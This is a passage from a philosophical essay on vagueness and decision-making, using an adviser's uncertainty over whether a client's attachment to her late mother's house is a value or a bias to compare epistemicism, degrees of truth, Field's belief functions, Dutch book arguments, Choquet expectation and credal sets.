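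Step 4 is a problem on either charge. Expected value is commonly defended on the ground that it predicts how things will go on average. An adviser who takes a hundred independent gambles on fair coins, each worth 10 or 0, will end up with about 500. Now suppose the adviser sells the houses of a hundred clients exactly like Mara. A sharpening has to treat exactly similar cases alike, so selling is worth 1,000 in total on one sharpening and 0 on the other, and neither total is near 500. The same would be true if a single coin toss decided all hundred gambles, and most people would still use expected values there. But the known chance of heads justifies their doing so, and Mara's adviser has no known chance that could justify it.

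Functionalists and those who think a credence must answer to evidence or truth still disagree about step 1. Step 2 is strong as a claim about evidence but weaker as a claim about choice, because people can act as though they had credences even if they can't say why those numbers are right. It also depends on the assumptions that there is no fact for the adviser to be ignorant of and that a claim cannot be partly true. Someone who denied either assumption could accept all of step 1 and still give the value reading a credence of 0.5.

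## Two defences of a single credence: hidden facts and degrees of truth

One can defend the adviser's 0.5 by saying that there is a fact about Mara's reluctance that is hidden from everyone, or by saying that nothing is hidden and her reluctance is partly a value. Either defence gives the number something to represent, and on either one, an adviser at 0.5 should find a tenant, though for different reasons.

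### A boundary that nobody can find

Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) defends *epistemicism*, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate. On this view, one particular grain turns a pile of sand into a heap, and a thing is a borderline case when we cannot find out which side of the boundary it is on. Mara's reluctance would then be either a value or a bias, and the adviser's 0.5 would be an ordinary credence about which it is. Step 2 of the argument against such credences concerns people who know that no fact settles a claim. If Williamson is right, a fact does settle whether Mara's reluctance is a value or a bias, so nobody can know that none does.

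Williamson holds that "bald" has an exact boundary even though nobody chose one. The boundary depends on how the whole community uses the word, and it would move if usage changed even slightly. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, quotes his example. Suppose someone says, correctly, that to be bald is to have fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp. If a few strangers had used the word a little differently, the boundary would have been at 3,831, and the same statement, made on the same evidence, would have been false. Because the person's belief could so easily have been false, it is a lucky guess and not knowledge.

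As Schoenfield notes, following Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor, epistemicists rely heavily on this explanation. It accounts for our failure to say where the boundaries are, and it separates vagueness from other kinds of ignorance, such as our ignorance of how many hairs Caesar had. It would also help Mara's adviser, because epistemicists can allow that a being with much greater powers than ours might know where the boundary lies. There could then be an oracle on the subject, and paying up to 4 units to consult it would make sense.

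Epistemicism doesn't supply the 0.5, though. Williams points out that philosophers also model ordinary uncertainty as suspended judgement or as a range of credences, and an epistemicist could adopt either. An adviser who wanted evidence for a particular number would presumably need to study how people use the word "value", since usage fixes the boundary.

Schoenfield thinks that for some questions this is the wrong sort of evidence. She imagines a couple agonizing over whether it is permissible to end a pregnancy at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple are experts on how words get their reference, and they conclude from the data that the abortion is permissible. That is a bizarre way to resolve a moral doubt, especially for someone who thinks that moral truths don't depend on what people think. But if Williamson's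 explanation applies to moral words, it could work in principle. The same method seems fine for "bald", because a survey of usage could reasonably settle whether a man counts as bald.

Williams makes a related objection, using a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Suppose people's use of "permissible" tracks good consequences on Earth and Kant's categorical imperative on Twin Earth. In both places people use the word to praise, to blame and to decide what to do. A visitor from Earth would think the Twin Earthers had mistaken views about what is permissible, not that they were talking about something else. So "permissible" seems to keep its reference through large changes in usage, whereas Williamson needs the reference of a vague word to shift with small ones. An epistemicist could reply that the word's reference may shift slightly as usage changes but never shift far.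 But Williams finds the Twin Earth story just as convincing when the two communities differ only over borderline cases.

The objection seems to carry over to "value" and "bias", though this is not obvious. "Bias" looks like a psychologist's term, and it might have covered more if psychologists had defined the endowment effect more broadly. But in Mara's table a bias is an error that her adviser should correct for, and in this use the word behaves like "permissible". If a community counted every attachment to an inherited thing as a bias, and its advisers sold inherited houses over their owners' protests, we would say that they were treating people badly, not that they meant something different by "bias".

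"Value" is harder to classify, because what a person cares about is partly a matter of psychology, and "cares about" might shift with usage as "bald" does. But then a survey of English speakers could settle whether Mara's reluctance counts as caring, and it is hard to see why her welfare should rise or fall by 10 units with the result. Williamson's explanation of why nobody finds the boundary applies only if the boundary shifts easily, and in that case it doesn't seem to matter to Mara which side she is on, though it may matter a great deal if the boundary is fixed.

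An epistemicist could instead adopt Roy Sorensen's suggestion that nothing in the world makes borderline truths true, so nothing connects us to them. Schoenfield objects that only contingent truths could lack a truthmaker in this way, and that moral truths are plausibly necessary. Her objection seems to apply to Mara's case too. The claim that Mara's reluctance is a value is contingent, since she might have had a different history, but the adviser already knows her history. The adviser doesn't know whether a drive with exactly that history and those effects is a value, and the answer to that question looks necessary.

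Domosławski (2022) defends an epistemicist account of how words, including moral words, get their reference. Sud, in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, discusses the challenge of finding a theory on which moral words are stable but their vagueness comes only from language. Meeting this challenge would not necessarily help the hedging policy, because if our language leaves open whether Mara's drive is a value, there is no hidden fact for the 0.5 credence to be about.

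### Indeterminacy in the world

Schoenfield concludes that if a robust form of moral realism is true, any moral vagueness is in the world itself, and would remain even if we spoke a perfect language and knew everything. Elizabeth Barnes and Williams have developed a theory of such *metaphysical indeterminacy*, which they treat as a basic feature of the world. On their theory, a sharpening is a complete description of the world that is not determinately wrong. In *Degree supervaluational logic*, Williams (2010) gives the example of a particle near the edge of Kilimanjaro, which one sharpening counts as part of the mountain and another doesn't. One of the two sharpenings is correct, but it is indeterminate which.

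Barnes and Ross Cameron apply the theory to the future. It may be indeterminate today whether flooding will halt tomorrow's trains, and they hold that we should still be uncertain about this in the ordinary way. The theory doesn't require the reference of words to shift, so moral words with stable reference pose no problem for it. Williams considers it a more promising way than epistemicism to treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. On this view, Mara's adviser could be 0.5 confident that her reluctance is a value, much as a commuter can be 0.5 confident that the trains will run.

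The main doubt is whether the theory differs from epistemicism. Gaskin (2021), in *Future Contingency and Classical Indeterminism*, discusses an argument he attributes to Hartry Field and Williamson. If either "it is a value" or "it is not a value" is true, it should be reasonable to wonder which is true, and which an all-knowing being would believe. But if an all-knowing being could tell us, then there is a hidden fact, as epistemicism holds.

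Gaskin replies that "indeterminately true" is not a special way of being true that God could detect. If it is indeterminately true that Mara's reluctance is a value, it is equally indeterminately true that it isn't. The same isn't true of hidden facts. If it is true but unknowable that Caesar had an even number of hairs, it doesn't follow that it is also false but unknowable.

The difference is real, but the hedging policy can't make much use of it. Gaskin defends the difference by saying that it is *not* reasonable to ask which of the two claims is true, but someone with a credence of 0.5 normally treats that question as open. Williams similarly worries that a theory that recommends ordinary uncertainty for both indeterminacy and ignorance cannot use Field's proposal to tell them apart by the attitudes that suit each.

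The commuter is also better placed than Mara's adviser, because they will find out tomorrow whether the trains ran and can use the chance of flooding as a starting number. Even so, Gaskin, who finds the theory attractive for vague words, thinks a version of the Field–Williamson argument succeeds against it in the case of the future.

### Uncertainty about facts and about what matters

Suppose one of these theories is right and the adviser's uncertainty is genuine. Williams then asks whether it concerns the facts or the norms. If you press a button that will either give everyone a headache or make good food appear, your uncertainty is factual, because you know how good each outcome would be but not which one you will get. If Alpha steps into a simulation of her perfect life, you may know exactly what will happen to her and still have normative uncertainty about whether pleasure in the company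 of simulated friends is good for her.

Williams thinks that only factual uncertainty should affect what a person ought to do. A person ought to maximize expected value on the correct scale of value, even if they don't know which scale is correct. In his example, an outcome is worth 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the alternative has an expected value of 0.8. It is borderline whether the condition holds, and the agent has a credence of 0.5 that it does. If the uncertainty is factual, the borderline outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent should take the alternative. If the uncertainty is normative, the borderline outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent can't know whether to prefer it.

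The difference is greater in Mara's case. If the adviser's uncertainty is factual, letting the house is best, as before. If it is normative, one column of the table is the correct scale. On Williams's view, letting is then wrong whichever column is correct, because the adviser ought either to keep the house or to sell it, even without knowing which.

He leans towards the factual interpretation, but knows of no compelling argument for it. A person can have a full description of the outcome and still not know its value, as if they didn't know which of two scales was in force. But they also know the moral rule word for word, and are unsure only whether it covers the case. Mara's adviser has a rule, to serve her values and correct her biases, and that supports the factual interpretation. But asking whether it matters that this was her mother's house is much more like asking about simulated friends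 than about the button. Armstrong and Mindermann's result points the same way, since they argue that separating values from errors takes a normative assumption.

A defender of hedging can still disagree with Williams about normative uncertainty. Williams treats the question of what someone who wants to be moral should rationally do when they don't know what morality requires as a separate one. Some philosophers would allow hedging in that case, and the adviser could say that this was the question all along.

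### A drive that is partly a value

The second defence appeals to degrees of truth instead of hidden facts. As Harry goes bald, it seems more natural to say that "Harry is bald" gets steadily closer to being true than to say that he crosses a line. Dorothy Edgington and Nicholas Smith, among others, have developed such theories. In the version Williams examines, a claim's degree is the proportion of sharpenings on which it is true, so a claim true on 90 per cent of them has degree 0.9. Williams calls these degrees of determinacy, but allows that one could also call them degrees of truth.

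On this approach, a person who knows all the facts should match their credence in a claim to its degree of truth. Their credence that Harry is bald should rise smoothly as he loses hair, and should be 0.5 when he is exactly halfway between bald and not bald. If Mara's reluctance is a value to degree 0.5, then 0.5 is the right credence in the value reading, and it is perfectly accurate. This defence accepts that the adviser has nothing left to find out, but it rejects step 2 because a credence can still match a known degree of truth.

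Williams illustrates how degrees of truth affect choice with the example of a bower bird that loves blue things. The bird values an outcome by the number of blue objects in it. There are currently N, all clearly blue. Pecking to the right creates one more clearly blue object, while pecking to the left creates two that are borderline blue.

We could state the bird's rule as "count the things that are blue" or as "count the things of which it is true that they are blue". On the first wording, it is indeterminate whether pecking left leads to N or N + 2, so it is also indeterminate which way the bird should peck. The second wording means the same in classical logic, but not to philosophers who think that borderline claims are neither true nor false. They can't accept that p and "it is true that p" are always equivalent. If they were, a borderline case would produce a contradiction, because "it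 is not true that p" would imply not-p and "it is not true that not-p" would imply not-not-p. For these philosophers, the second wording is a separate rule that gives a definite answer, though the answer depends on what one thinks a borderline case is.

| Status of "this is blue" in a borderline case | Value of pecking left | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | N | Right |
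| Both true and false | N + 2 | Left |
| True to degree 0.6 | N + 1.2 | Left |
| True to degree 0.4 | N + 0.8 | Right |

The last two rows use a third version of the rule, which adds up the degrees to which things are blue, so two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 contribute 1.2.

Mara's adviser can likewise weight each column of the table by the degree to which its reading is true. If her reluctance is a value to degree 0.5, the sums are the same as under the hedging policy, and the adviser should find a tenant.

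But keeping the house is now worth 5 for certain, because the house matters to Mara to degree 0.5. When there was a hidden fact, the 5 was an average of two possible outcomes, 10 and 0, and the adviser let the house as insurance, giving up 4 units to avoid the risk of losing all 10. Letting it is now a compromise, like dividing an estate between two people who each have half a claim to it.

On this view, the oracle that was worth up to 4 units is worth nothing, because the adviser already knows the degree. Caution also stops being relevant. If letting is worth only 4.5, an adviser who dislikes risk may reasonably prefer it to a gamble between 10 and 0, but not to a certain 5. An adviser who sells the houses of a hundred clients exactly like Mara now gets a total of 500, not 1,000 or 0. And when Mara's sister asks why there are tenants in the house, the adviser can give her a proper answer,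 which is that the house does matter to Mara, but only up to a point.

All of this depends on the rule that weights each reading by its degree of truth, and a theory of truth alone can't establish that rule, because it is a claim about what is good for Mara. A bower bird might care only about objects that are fully blue, and a trustee might think that only a clear value justifies turning down a fair offer. Williams makes the same point against people who find indeterminate value everywhere, since they too have to argue for their wording of the rule. He also thinks the method is less natural for trade-offs between two different goods. If Mara clearly cares about both the house and her freedom, but there is no fact about how much of one is worth how much of the other, there may be no suitable claim that is true to a degree to put into the rule.

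Williams considers another use of degrees for cases where it remains indeterminate what one ought to do. On this rule, an option is permissible if "this option is objectively permissible" is at least as true of it as of any alternative. Suppose I have promised the bower bird something blue and have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Under the rule, I should give it the spoon. If I have to choose between the fork and a red knife, I should give it the fork. Both answers seem right. But the rule also forbids Mara's adviser to let the house, because "letting is best" is false on both sharpenings and so has degree 0, while "keeping is best" and "selling is best" each have degree 0.5.

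Williams notes that choosing the option most likely to be permissible is a mistake under ordinary uncertainty, as the flooded mine example shows. This is less clearly a mistake here, where nothing is at risk. Someone who wants degrees of truth to support letting therefore has to use them earlier, when working out how good each outcome is for Mara. Using them only to decide which option is permissible would lead them to reject letting.

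### Where the degrees come from

If there are finitely many sharpenings, Williams can get the degrees by counting. Mara's case has two, one for each reading, which gives 0.5, but the example used two only for simplicity. Suppose there are three admissible standards for how well an attachment must fit with the rest of a person's life before it counts as a value, and Mara's reluctance meets two of them. Its degree is then 2/3, keeping is worth about 6.7, and the adviser should keep the house. If someone then notices that the third standard was really two slightly different ones, and her reluctance fails both, the degree falls to 2/4 and the adviser should let it, even though nothing about Mara has changed.

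Williams is agnostic about whether there is a sensible way to count sharpenings when there are infinitely many. One could instead give them unequal weights. For the open future, the natural weights are objective chances. For words whose meaning we have left undecided, a set of sharpenings might get more weight the better it fits the facts that give the word its meaning. Williams expects any such proposal to be controversial, and sets the matter aside because his results about logic don't depend on it.

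The adviser can't set it aside. Mara's reluctance would plausibly be more of a value if she spent every holiday at the house, and less of one if she had felt the same about her mother's old microwave. Comparisons like these give the degrees some content, but they don't show whether the degree is above or below 0.6, which the adviser needs to know. The weights on sharpenings are therefore open to the same charge of arbitrariness as the 0.5.

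### Degrees and conjunction

Williams's version of degrees avoids the problem that conjunctions raised for Schiffer's partial beliefs. Contradictions have degree 0, and so does "Tim is tall and Tek is not" when Tek is taller. But one can't calculate the degree of a conjunction from the degrees of its parts.

The two readings exclude each other and their degrees add up to 1, so the weights in the adviser's table obey the ordinary laws of probability. But when several drives are involved, the adviser can't simply multiply their degrees. Suppose Mara's attachment to the house and her attachment to the piano in it are each values to degree 0.5. It doesn't follow that "both are values" is true to degree 0.25. If the two attachments are alike in every relevant way, each sharpening treats them the same, so "both are values" is true to degree 0.5.

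Reasoning about the degrees themselves raises a stranger problem. Williams counts an argument as valid if the conclusion can never have a lower degree than the premise. Every classically valid argument passes this test, but he finds that a claim can imply B and imply C without implying "B and C". In Mara's case, the premise "Her reluctance is a value, and it is a value to degree exactly 0.5" can never have a degree above 0.5. Whenever it reaches 0.5, so do both "it is a value" and "it is not a value". The premise therefore implies each of these but not their conjunction, which has degree 0.

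Williams argues that such failures do little damage to ordinary reasoning. They don't affect the adviser's sum either, because it doesn't use the degree of truth of any contradiction. But an adviser who explained the decision by saying "it is a value, and it is a value to degree 0.5" would have said something at most half true. It would be better to report only the degree.

### The small-improvement test

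Both defences imply that a small bonus can settle the choice between keeping and selling, but an extra $50 from the buyer did not seem to settle it. Suppose there are no tenants after all, and a neighbour offers to mow the lawn for free if the house stays in the family, which adds 0.1 to the value of keeping it on both readings. At 0.5, keeping is now worth 5.1 and selling 5. The adviser must then keep the house, whether the 0.5 is a credence about a hidden fact or a degree of truth, even though the choice seems as hard as before.

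Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses desserts to reconstruct a fuller version of Chang's argument about the torn donor. You have tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better than the other. Whipped cream makes the pie taste better, but still not better than the sorbet. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the pie with cream would have been better than the sorbet. So they were not equally good, and none of the usual three relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

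A defender of the 0.5 could say that the adviser's sense of the dilemma is too coarse to register a difference of 0.1. With the lawn included, keeping is the better option only if the weight on the value reading is above 0.495, and nobody can tell by introspection whether theirs is 0.49 or 0.5. Chang's dessert example is meant to rule out this kind of ignorance, because people know how things taste to them. Mara has no such authority over whether her reluctance is a value, so ignorance remains a better explanation for her than for the person choosing a dessert. The defender can also say that the test has no effect while letting is available, because an extra 0.1 brings keeping to only 5.1 and letting is still worth 6.

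Chang's own explanation is that the options are *on a par*, a fourth relation in which two things are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Parity differs from equality because the pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. Single numbers can't reproduce this pattern, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Goodman concludes that an AI system trained to maximize a single number can't represent such choices, and that learning a person's values as a reward function will therefore sometimes fail.

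Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one of them by committing to it. Mara could decide to be someone who keeps her mother's house, and that decision would count in favour of keeping it. Her adviser probably could not do this for her. If keeping and selling are on a par, the adviser may help most by asking her to choose, rather than asking her to report what she already values.

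The philosopher John Broome explains hard comparisons without a fourth relation. Williams, following Broome, says there is no fact about how much extra art for poor children is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough, so it is indeterminate which of the donor's two charities does more good. Chang would say that neither charity is better, whereas on Broome's account one of them is better on each sharpening, but it is indeterminate which.

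Mara's case is indeterminate by assumption, so Broome's account fits it. With the lawn included, keeping beats selling by 10.1 to 0 on the value reading and loses by 0.1 to 10 on the bias reading. So it is still indeterminate which is better, as it was before the neighbour's offer. Adding degrees of truth to this account would again give keeping a score of 5.1 and require Mara to keep the house, so anyone impressed by the test has a reason to leave the weights out.

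But without weights, even a large improvement may not settle which option is better. If the neighbour's offer were worth 9 instead of 0.1, keeping would win by 19 to 0 on one reading and lose by 9 to 10 on the other, so it would still be indeterminate which option was better. It is about as hard to believe that an improvement of 9 should not settle what happens to the house as it is to believe that a free lawn service should.

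## Believing neither reading

Once the two readings have weights, a free lawn service can decide what happens to Mara's house. An adviser who finds that hard to accept might give no weight to either reading. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field 2000) proposes a theory of credence with this result. Ordinarily, a person's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. Field thinks this should hold only when the person is sure that the question has a determinate answer. On his theory, a person's credence in a claim should equal their credence that it is *determinately* true. Mara's adviser knows that her reluctance is neither determinately a value nor determinately a bias, so the adviser's credence in each reading should be 0.

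Field wants to explain what "determinately" means. The usual explanation is that a claim is determinately true if it is true on every admissible sharpening. He finds this circular, because one must already know which questions have no determinate answer to say which sharpenings are admissible. He suggests explaining the word through the attitudes associated with it, much as philosophers explain objective chance through its effect on what people expect. On his account, regarding a question as indeterminate means having credences in its two answers that add up to less than 1.

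He applies this to the question of how large the set of real numbers is, which the standard axioms of set theory leave open. A mathematician whose credences in a proposed answer and its negation add up to 1 may ask which is right and look for evidence. One who regards the question as indeterminate will think that talk of evidence is misguided and that each possibility is worth developing.

Field starts with an ordinary probability function P that also covers claims about what is determinate. He defines a person's real credence in A as Q(A) = P(A is determinately true) and treats P as a device with no psychological reality. Suppose P gives 0.3 to Mara's reluctance being determinately a value, 0.2 to its being determinately a bias, and 0.5 to neither being determinate. The adviser's credences in the two readings are 0.3 and 0.2. Both fall to 0 if the adviser becomes certain that there is no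 answer, and they add up to 1 if the adviser becomes certain that there is one.

Someone with a credence of 0 in a claim has usually ruled it out and is certain of its negation. Mara's adviser has a credence of 0 in both the value reading and its negation. To mark the difference, Field suggests recording an interval from the credence in the claim to 1 minus the credence in its negation. A claim known to be false gets 0 to 0, the claim that a fair coin will land heads gets 0.5 to 0.5, and the value reading gets 0 to 1.

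### One weight on two readings

Field's credences obey the rules for *belief functions*, also called Dempster–Shafer functions, which Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to vagueness. The adviser can distribute one unit of belief among the value reading, the bias reading, and the pair. Belief placed on the pair is belief that one reading or the other holds, and it is not divided between them.

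| Adviser's state | Value alone | Bias alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Suspects there is no answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Certain there is no answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The credence in a claim is the total weight that guarantees it. All the weight guarantees "It is a value or a bias", so that claim has a credence of 1 in every row. In ordinary probability, if A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of their separate credences. For a belief function, it is at least that sum and can be higher. In the last row, it is 1 even though the credences in "It is a value" and "It is a bias" are both 0.

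This looks like a mistake. Someone who was certain that one of two horses had won a race, but had no confidence in either horse having won, would seem to have misunderstood something. Field replies that we are assuming anyone who accepts classical logic must also have classical probabilities. He illustrates the alternative with an example from Robert Brandom. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and swapping them throughout a mathematical statement never changes whether it is true. A community that discovered these numbers independently might call the two roots "slash" and "backslash". One of these names must stand for our i, but nothing about their mathematics or ours could favour either. Field is certain that slash or backslash is i, but has a credence of 0 in each possibility.

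The example makes it plausible that there is nothing to investigate. It is less persuasive about the zeros, because a supporter of the hedging policy could use the same symmetry to justify giving each name 0.5.

Williams's blog post *Paracompleteness and credences in contradictions* (2008) describes a more radical view that Field took later. On that view, a person who is certain that a claim is indeterminate rejects the claim, its negation, and also "either it is true or it is not", so they no longer accept that one of two rejected claims holds. The credences in a claim and its negation once again add up to the credence in "one or the other", but that credence can be anywhere from 1 down to 0. Contradictions always get credence 0. Williams prefers this to the common view that indeterminate claims are half true, on which "Jim is bald and not bald" can deserve the same credence as a fair coin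 landing heads.

Under the theory of 2000, Mara's adviser is certain that one of the two readings holds. The later view would leave the adviser with no confidence even in that, and so unable to rely on the fact that letting the house is worth 6 on each reading.

### Bets that pay only on determinate truth

In *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, Dietz objects that credences like Field's lead to a sure loss. Suppose the adviser will buy or sell tickets at prices that match the credences. One ticket pays £1 if Mara's reluctance is a value, and the other pays £1 if it is a bias. With both credences at 0, the adviser will give the two tickets away. One of them must win, so the adviser loses £1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and many regard exposure to one as a sign of irrationality.

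The argument assumes that one of the tickets pays out. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris 2001) gives a general proof that extends Dutch book arguments to other logics. *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams 2013) explains what follows from Paris's work if a ticket pays only when the claim on it is determinately true. The payouts for three tickets in the three possible situations are as follows.

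| Situation | "Value" | "Bias" | "One or the other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinately a value | £1 | £0 | £1 |
| Determinately a bias | £0 | £1 | £1 |
| Indeterminate | £0 | £0 | £1 |

A set of prices avoids a sure loss exactly when it is a weighted average of the rows. The prices of the "value" and "bias" tickets can therefore add up to anything from £0 to £1, while the ticket on "one or the other" always costs £1. More generally, the prices that avoid a sure loss under this payout rule are exactly the belief functions. An adviser who is certain of the bottom row should price the three tickets at £0, £0 and £1. An adviser with a credence of 0.5 in each reading would buy the "value" and "bias" tickets for 50p each and get nothing back in that row, so hedging is now the policy that leads to a sure loss.

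Williams extends the result to any theory that gives indeterminate claims a truth value between 0 and 1, where a bet on a claim pays that fraction of the prize. He argues similarly that if a person's credences are not a weighted average of the possible truth values, some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every situation.

But the result is so general that it doesn't favour Field's theory over its rivals. If a ticket on an indeterminate claim pays 50p, then 50p is the safe price and the adviser's 0.5 is coherent again. If the bookmaker cancels the bet and returns the stake, a person who knows the claim is indeterminate can't lose at any price. So one needs a separate reason for paying only on determinate truth. In *Nonclassical probability, convex hulls, and Dutch books*, Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński doubt that the usual notions of bets and Dutch books are much use outside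 classical logic, and propose two new ways to understand Dutch books there.

Dietz also objects that Field gives no reason to think that Q, rather than the ordinary probability function P, represents what the person believes. Field might reply that betting makes no sense when no correct answer will ever emerge. Dietz answers that this doesn't show what should replace ordinary probability. The point about betting also seems to apply to questions that have an answer nobody can find, such as how many hairs Caesar had. To treat the two kinds of question differently, Field would need an independent account of what it is for there to be no fact, but he hoped to explain that through credences.

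The ticket prices provide some of what Dietz asks for, because they give Q a meaning as the fair prices of bets on determinate truth. Field can't use them to define "determinately", since the payout rule already uses the word. Mara's adviser doesn't need to define it and can still use the prices.

Dietz also objects to Field's claim that the amount by which the two credences together fall short of 1 measures how far a person regards the question as indeterminate. He constructs two claims such that a person has credence 0 in each claim and in its negation. The person is certain that the first claim is indeterminate but has credence 0 that the second is, because it is unsettled whether the second is a borderline case. Field's own formulas allow this mismatch. Dietz shows that a stronger logic for "determinately" would remove it, but he finds it implausible that there are no borderline cases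 of borderline cases, as that logic requires.

The objection doesn't affect Mara's case as long as it is settled that her drive is indeterminate. If even that were unsettled, the two zeros wouldn't show whether the adviser believed the drive was indeterminate.

### Choosing with two zeros

If both credences are 0, keeping, selling and letting the house all have an expected value of 0. Burning it down does too, even if that is worth −100 on both readings. An adviser who is certain that one of the readings holds should be able to tell that letting the house is better than burning it down.

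The hedging policy's sum goes wrong even before the credences reach 0. With credences of 0.3 and 0.2, it gives letting a value of 3, although letting is worth 6 on either reading. It ranks the options as credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would, so in effect it divides the weight on the pair in proportion to the credences in the two separate readings. It can't do this when all the weight is on the pair, because both of those credences are then 0.

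A standard replacement is the *Choquet expectation*. It starts with what an option guarantees and adds each further gain, multiplied by the credence that the option will reach it. Keeping the house guarantees 0 and brings a further 10 only if Mara's reluctance is a value. The credence in that is 0, so keeping it scores 0 + 10 × 0 = 0. Selling it also scores 0. Letting it guarantees 6, so that option scores 6.

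For belief functions, an equivalent method is to multiply each portion of weight by the option's worst possible result within that portion and add the products. The adviser uses the result in the value column for weight on the value reading alone, the result in the bias column for weight on the bias reading alone, and the worse of the two for weight on the pair.

| Option | Ordinary sum, credences 0 and 0 | Choquet, credences 0 and 0 | Choquet, credences 0.3 and 0.2 |
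|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sell | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Let it out | 0 | 6 | 6 |

So the adviser finds a tenant, as a hedger would at even odds, but for a different reason. The hedger thinks keeping the house has an even chance of being worth 10, and prefers a certain 6 to an average of 5. The adviser believes neither reading of Mara's reluctance and acts from caution, because the adviser is certain that letting the house would do her good but has no confidence that keeping or selling it would.

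This caution is extreme. At even odds, the hedging policy rejects letting when it is worth only 4. The Choquet expectation would still choose it at 4, or at 1, because the other options guarantee nothing. (Choosing by the worst case with a set of credences that runs all the way from 0 to 1 gives the same results.)

Believing neither reading doesn't avoid the problem of small improvements either. With the free lawn service and no prospect of tenants, keeping the house guarantees 0.1 and selling it guarantees 0, so the adviser must keep it.

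### The spoon, the fork and the knife

One could apply the same attitude to what the adviser is *permitted* to do, without calculating how good each option is. Williams examines this approach for people who think that indeterminate claims are not true and therefore have no confidence in them. Suppose the only options are keeping and selling, and it is indeterminate which is permissible. These people reject both the claim that keeping is permissible and the claim that it is impermissible, and they reject the same two claims about selling.

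They could say that an option is allowed only if it is true that it is permissible. Under this rule, the adviser may neither keep the house nor sell it, which Williams considers useless as advice. Or they could say that an option is forbidden only if it is true that it is impermissible. Williams thinks they should prefer this second rule, which lets the adviser do either.

The promise to bring the bower bird something blue causes trouble for the second rule. Surely you should bring the blue spoon and not the greenish-blue fork, but the rule allows either, because it is not true that bringing the fork is impermissible.

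The first rule correctly chooses the spoon, but when the choice is between the fork and the red knife, it forbids both. Williams leaves this as a puzzle for people who reject indeterminate claims. His own theory, mind-making, also permits the fork, but it holds that a good agent will bring the spoon because that is the only reliable way to do what is permissible.

The Choquet expectation does somewhat better. If keeping the promise is worth 10 and breaking it is worth 0, the spoon scores 10 and the fork 0, so you bring the spoon. But the knife also scores 0, so the expectation doesn't rank the fork above the knife. An extra rule could break ties in favour of an option that is at least as good on every sharpening and better on some. That gives the right answer, but only because of the extra rule, since the adviser's zeros don't reflect the fork's advantage.

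The two approaches also disagree about Mara's tenants. Letting the house is not the best option on either sharpening, so if the adviser ought to choose the best option, it is determinately true that letting is impermissible. Both permission rules therefore forbid it, while the Choquet expectation recommends it. An adviser who believes neither reading could use either approach, so the attitude alone doesn't settle whether to let the house.

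### Whether the caution follows from the attitude

A belief function with all its weight on the pair implies only that keeping and selling are each worth between 0 and 10 and that letting is worth 6. The Choquet expectation takes the lower end of each range. Field's theory doesn't require this, and an equally consistent adviser could take the upper end, which makes keeping and selling worth 10 each and rules out letting. An adviser could also give the best case a weight of a and the worst case 1 − a. Keeping and selling are then worth 10a each, and letting is best only if a is below 0.6. When a is 0.5, keeping, selling and letting are worth 5, 5 and 6, as they are under the hedging policy at even odds.

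Someone might try to derive the caution from a principle about Mara's welfare. Suppose keeping the house is worth 10 to her if it is *true* that her reluctance is a value, and otherwise nothing. If indeterminate claims are not true, keeping the house is worth 0. By the same reasoning, selling it is worth 0, and letting it is worth 6 because it is true that her reluctance is either a value or a bias. These are the Choquet scores, and the adviser gets them without assuming any caution.

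But one could also say that keeping the house is worth 10 to Mara *unless* it is true that her reluctance is a bias. This fits the original table just as well, since it also gives 10 in the value column and 0 in the bias column, but it makes keeping worth 10 when her reluctance is indeterminate. The same change of wording makes selling worth 10 too, so letting the house comes last. To choose between the wordings, the adviser has to decide, without help from any theory of credence, whether Mara's attachment counts in favour of keeping the house only if it is a value, or unless it is a bias.

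In *Probability and nonclassical logic*, Williams sets out a decision rule that averages over complete situations, including those in which a claim is indeterminate, instead of using the worst case. The rule requires a value for each situation. He offers it to show that a theory of choice is possible here, without claiming that it is the right one. To use it, Mara's adviser would need a third column showing how well each option serves her if her reluctance is neither determinately a value nor determinately a bias. With the Choquet scores, that column would read 0, 0 and 6, whereas someone who thought an indeterminate attachment half matters would write 5, 5 and 6.

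It is also unclear what the caution protects Mara from. When a fact is hidden, a cautious adviser guards against later finding that keeping the house was worth 0. If her drive is indeterminate, there is no such fact to find. A better defence of caution might appeal to the adviser's role, since people who act for others may have a duty to rely only on benefits they can vouch for. That duty would support finding a tenant at 6, but it would also support it at 1, when many people would think the adviser was doing Mara very little good.

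## Sets of credences in place of one credence

A belief function that puts all its weight on the pair of readings allows any credence in the value reading from 0 to 1. The adviser could treat that whole range as a state of belief without acting on the worst case. A *credal set* represents one person's state of belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single function. Mara's reluctance has only two readings, so each function in her adviser's set is determined by one number, p, the credence in the value reading.

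Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, was defending credal sets by 1974. Levi's *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (reprinted in 2016) begins with how people use judgements of uncertainty to choose a policy. People with an aim should prefer a policy that guarantees them against failure, and if there is none, they should make failure as improbable as they can. But people don't always have a single figure for how probable failure is. Williams contrasts someone watching a fair coin spin, who can be half-confident of heads, with someone considering the state of the economy in a few years' time. Statistics have been a poor guide to the economy, and it seems to some philosophers to call for a more radical uncertainty, in which a person is open to a range of levels of confidence.

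### Thin evidence and missing facts

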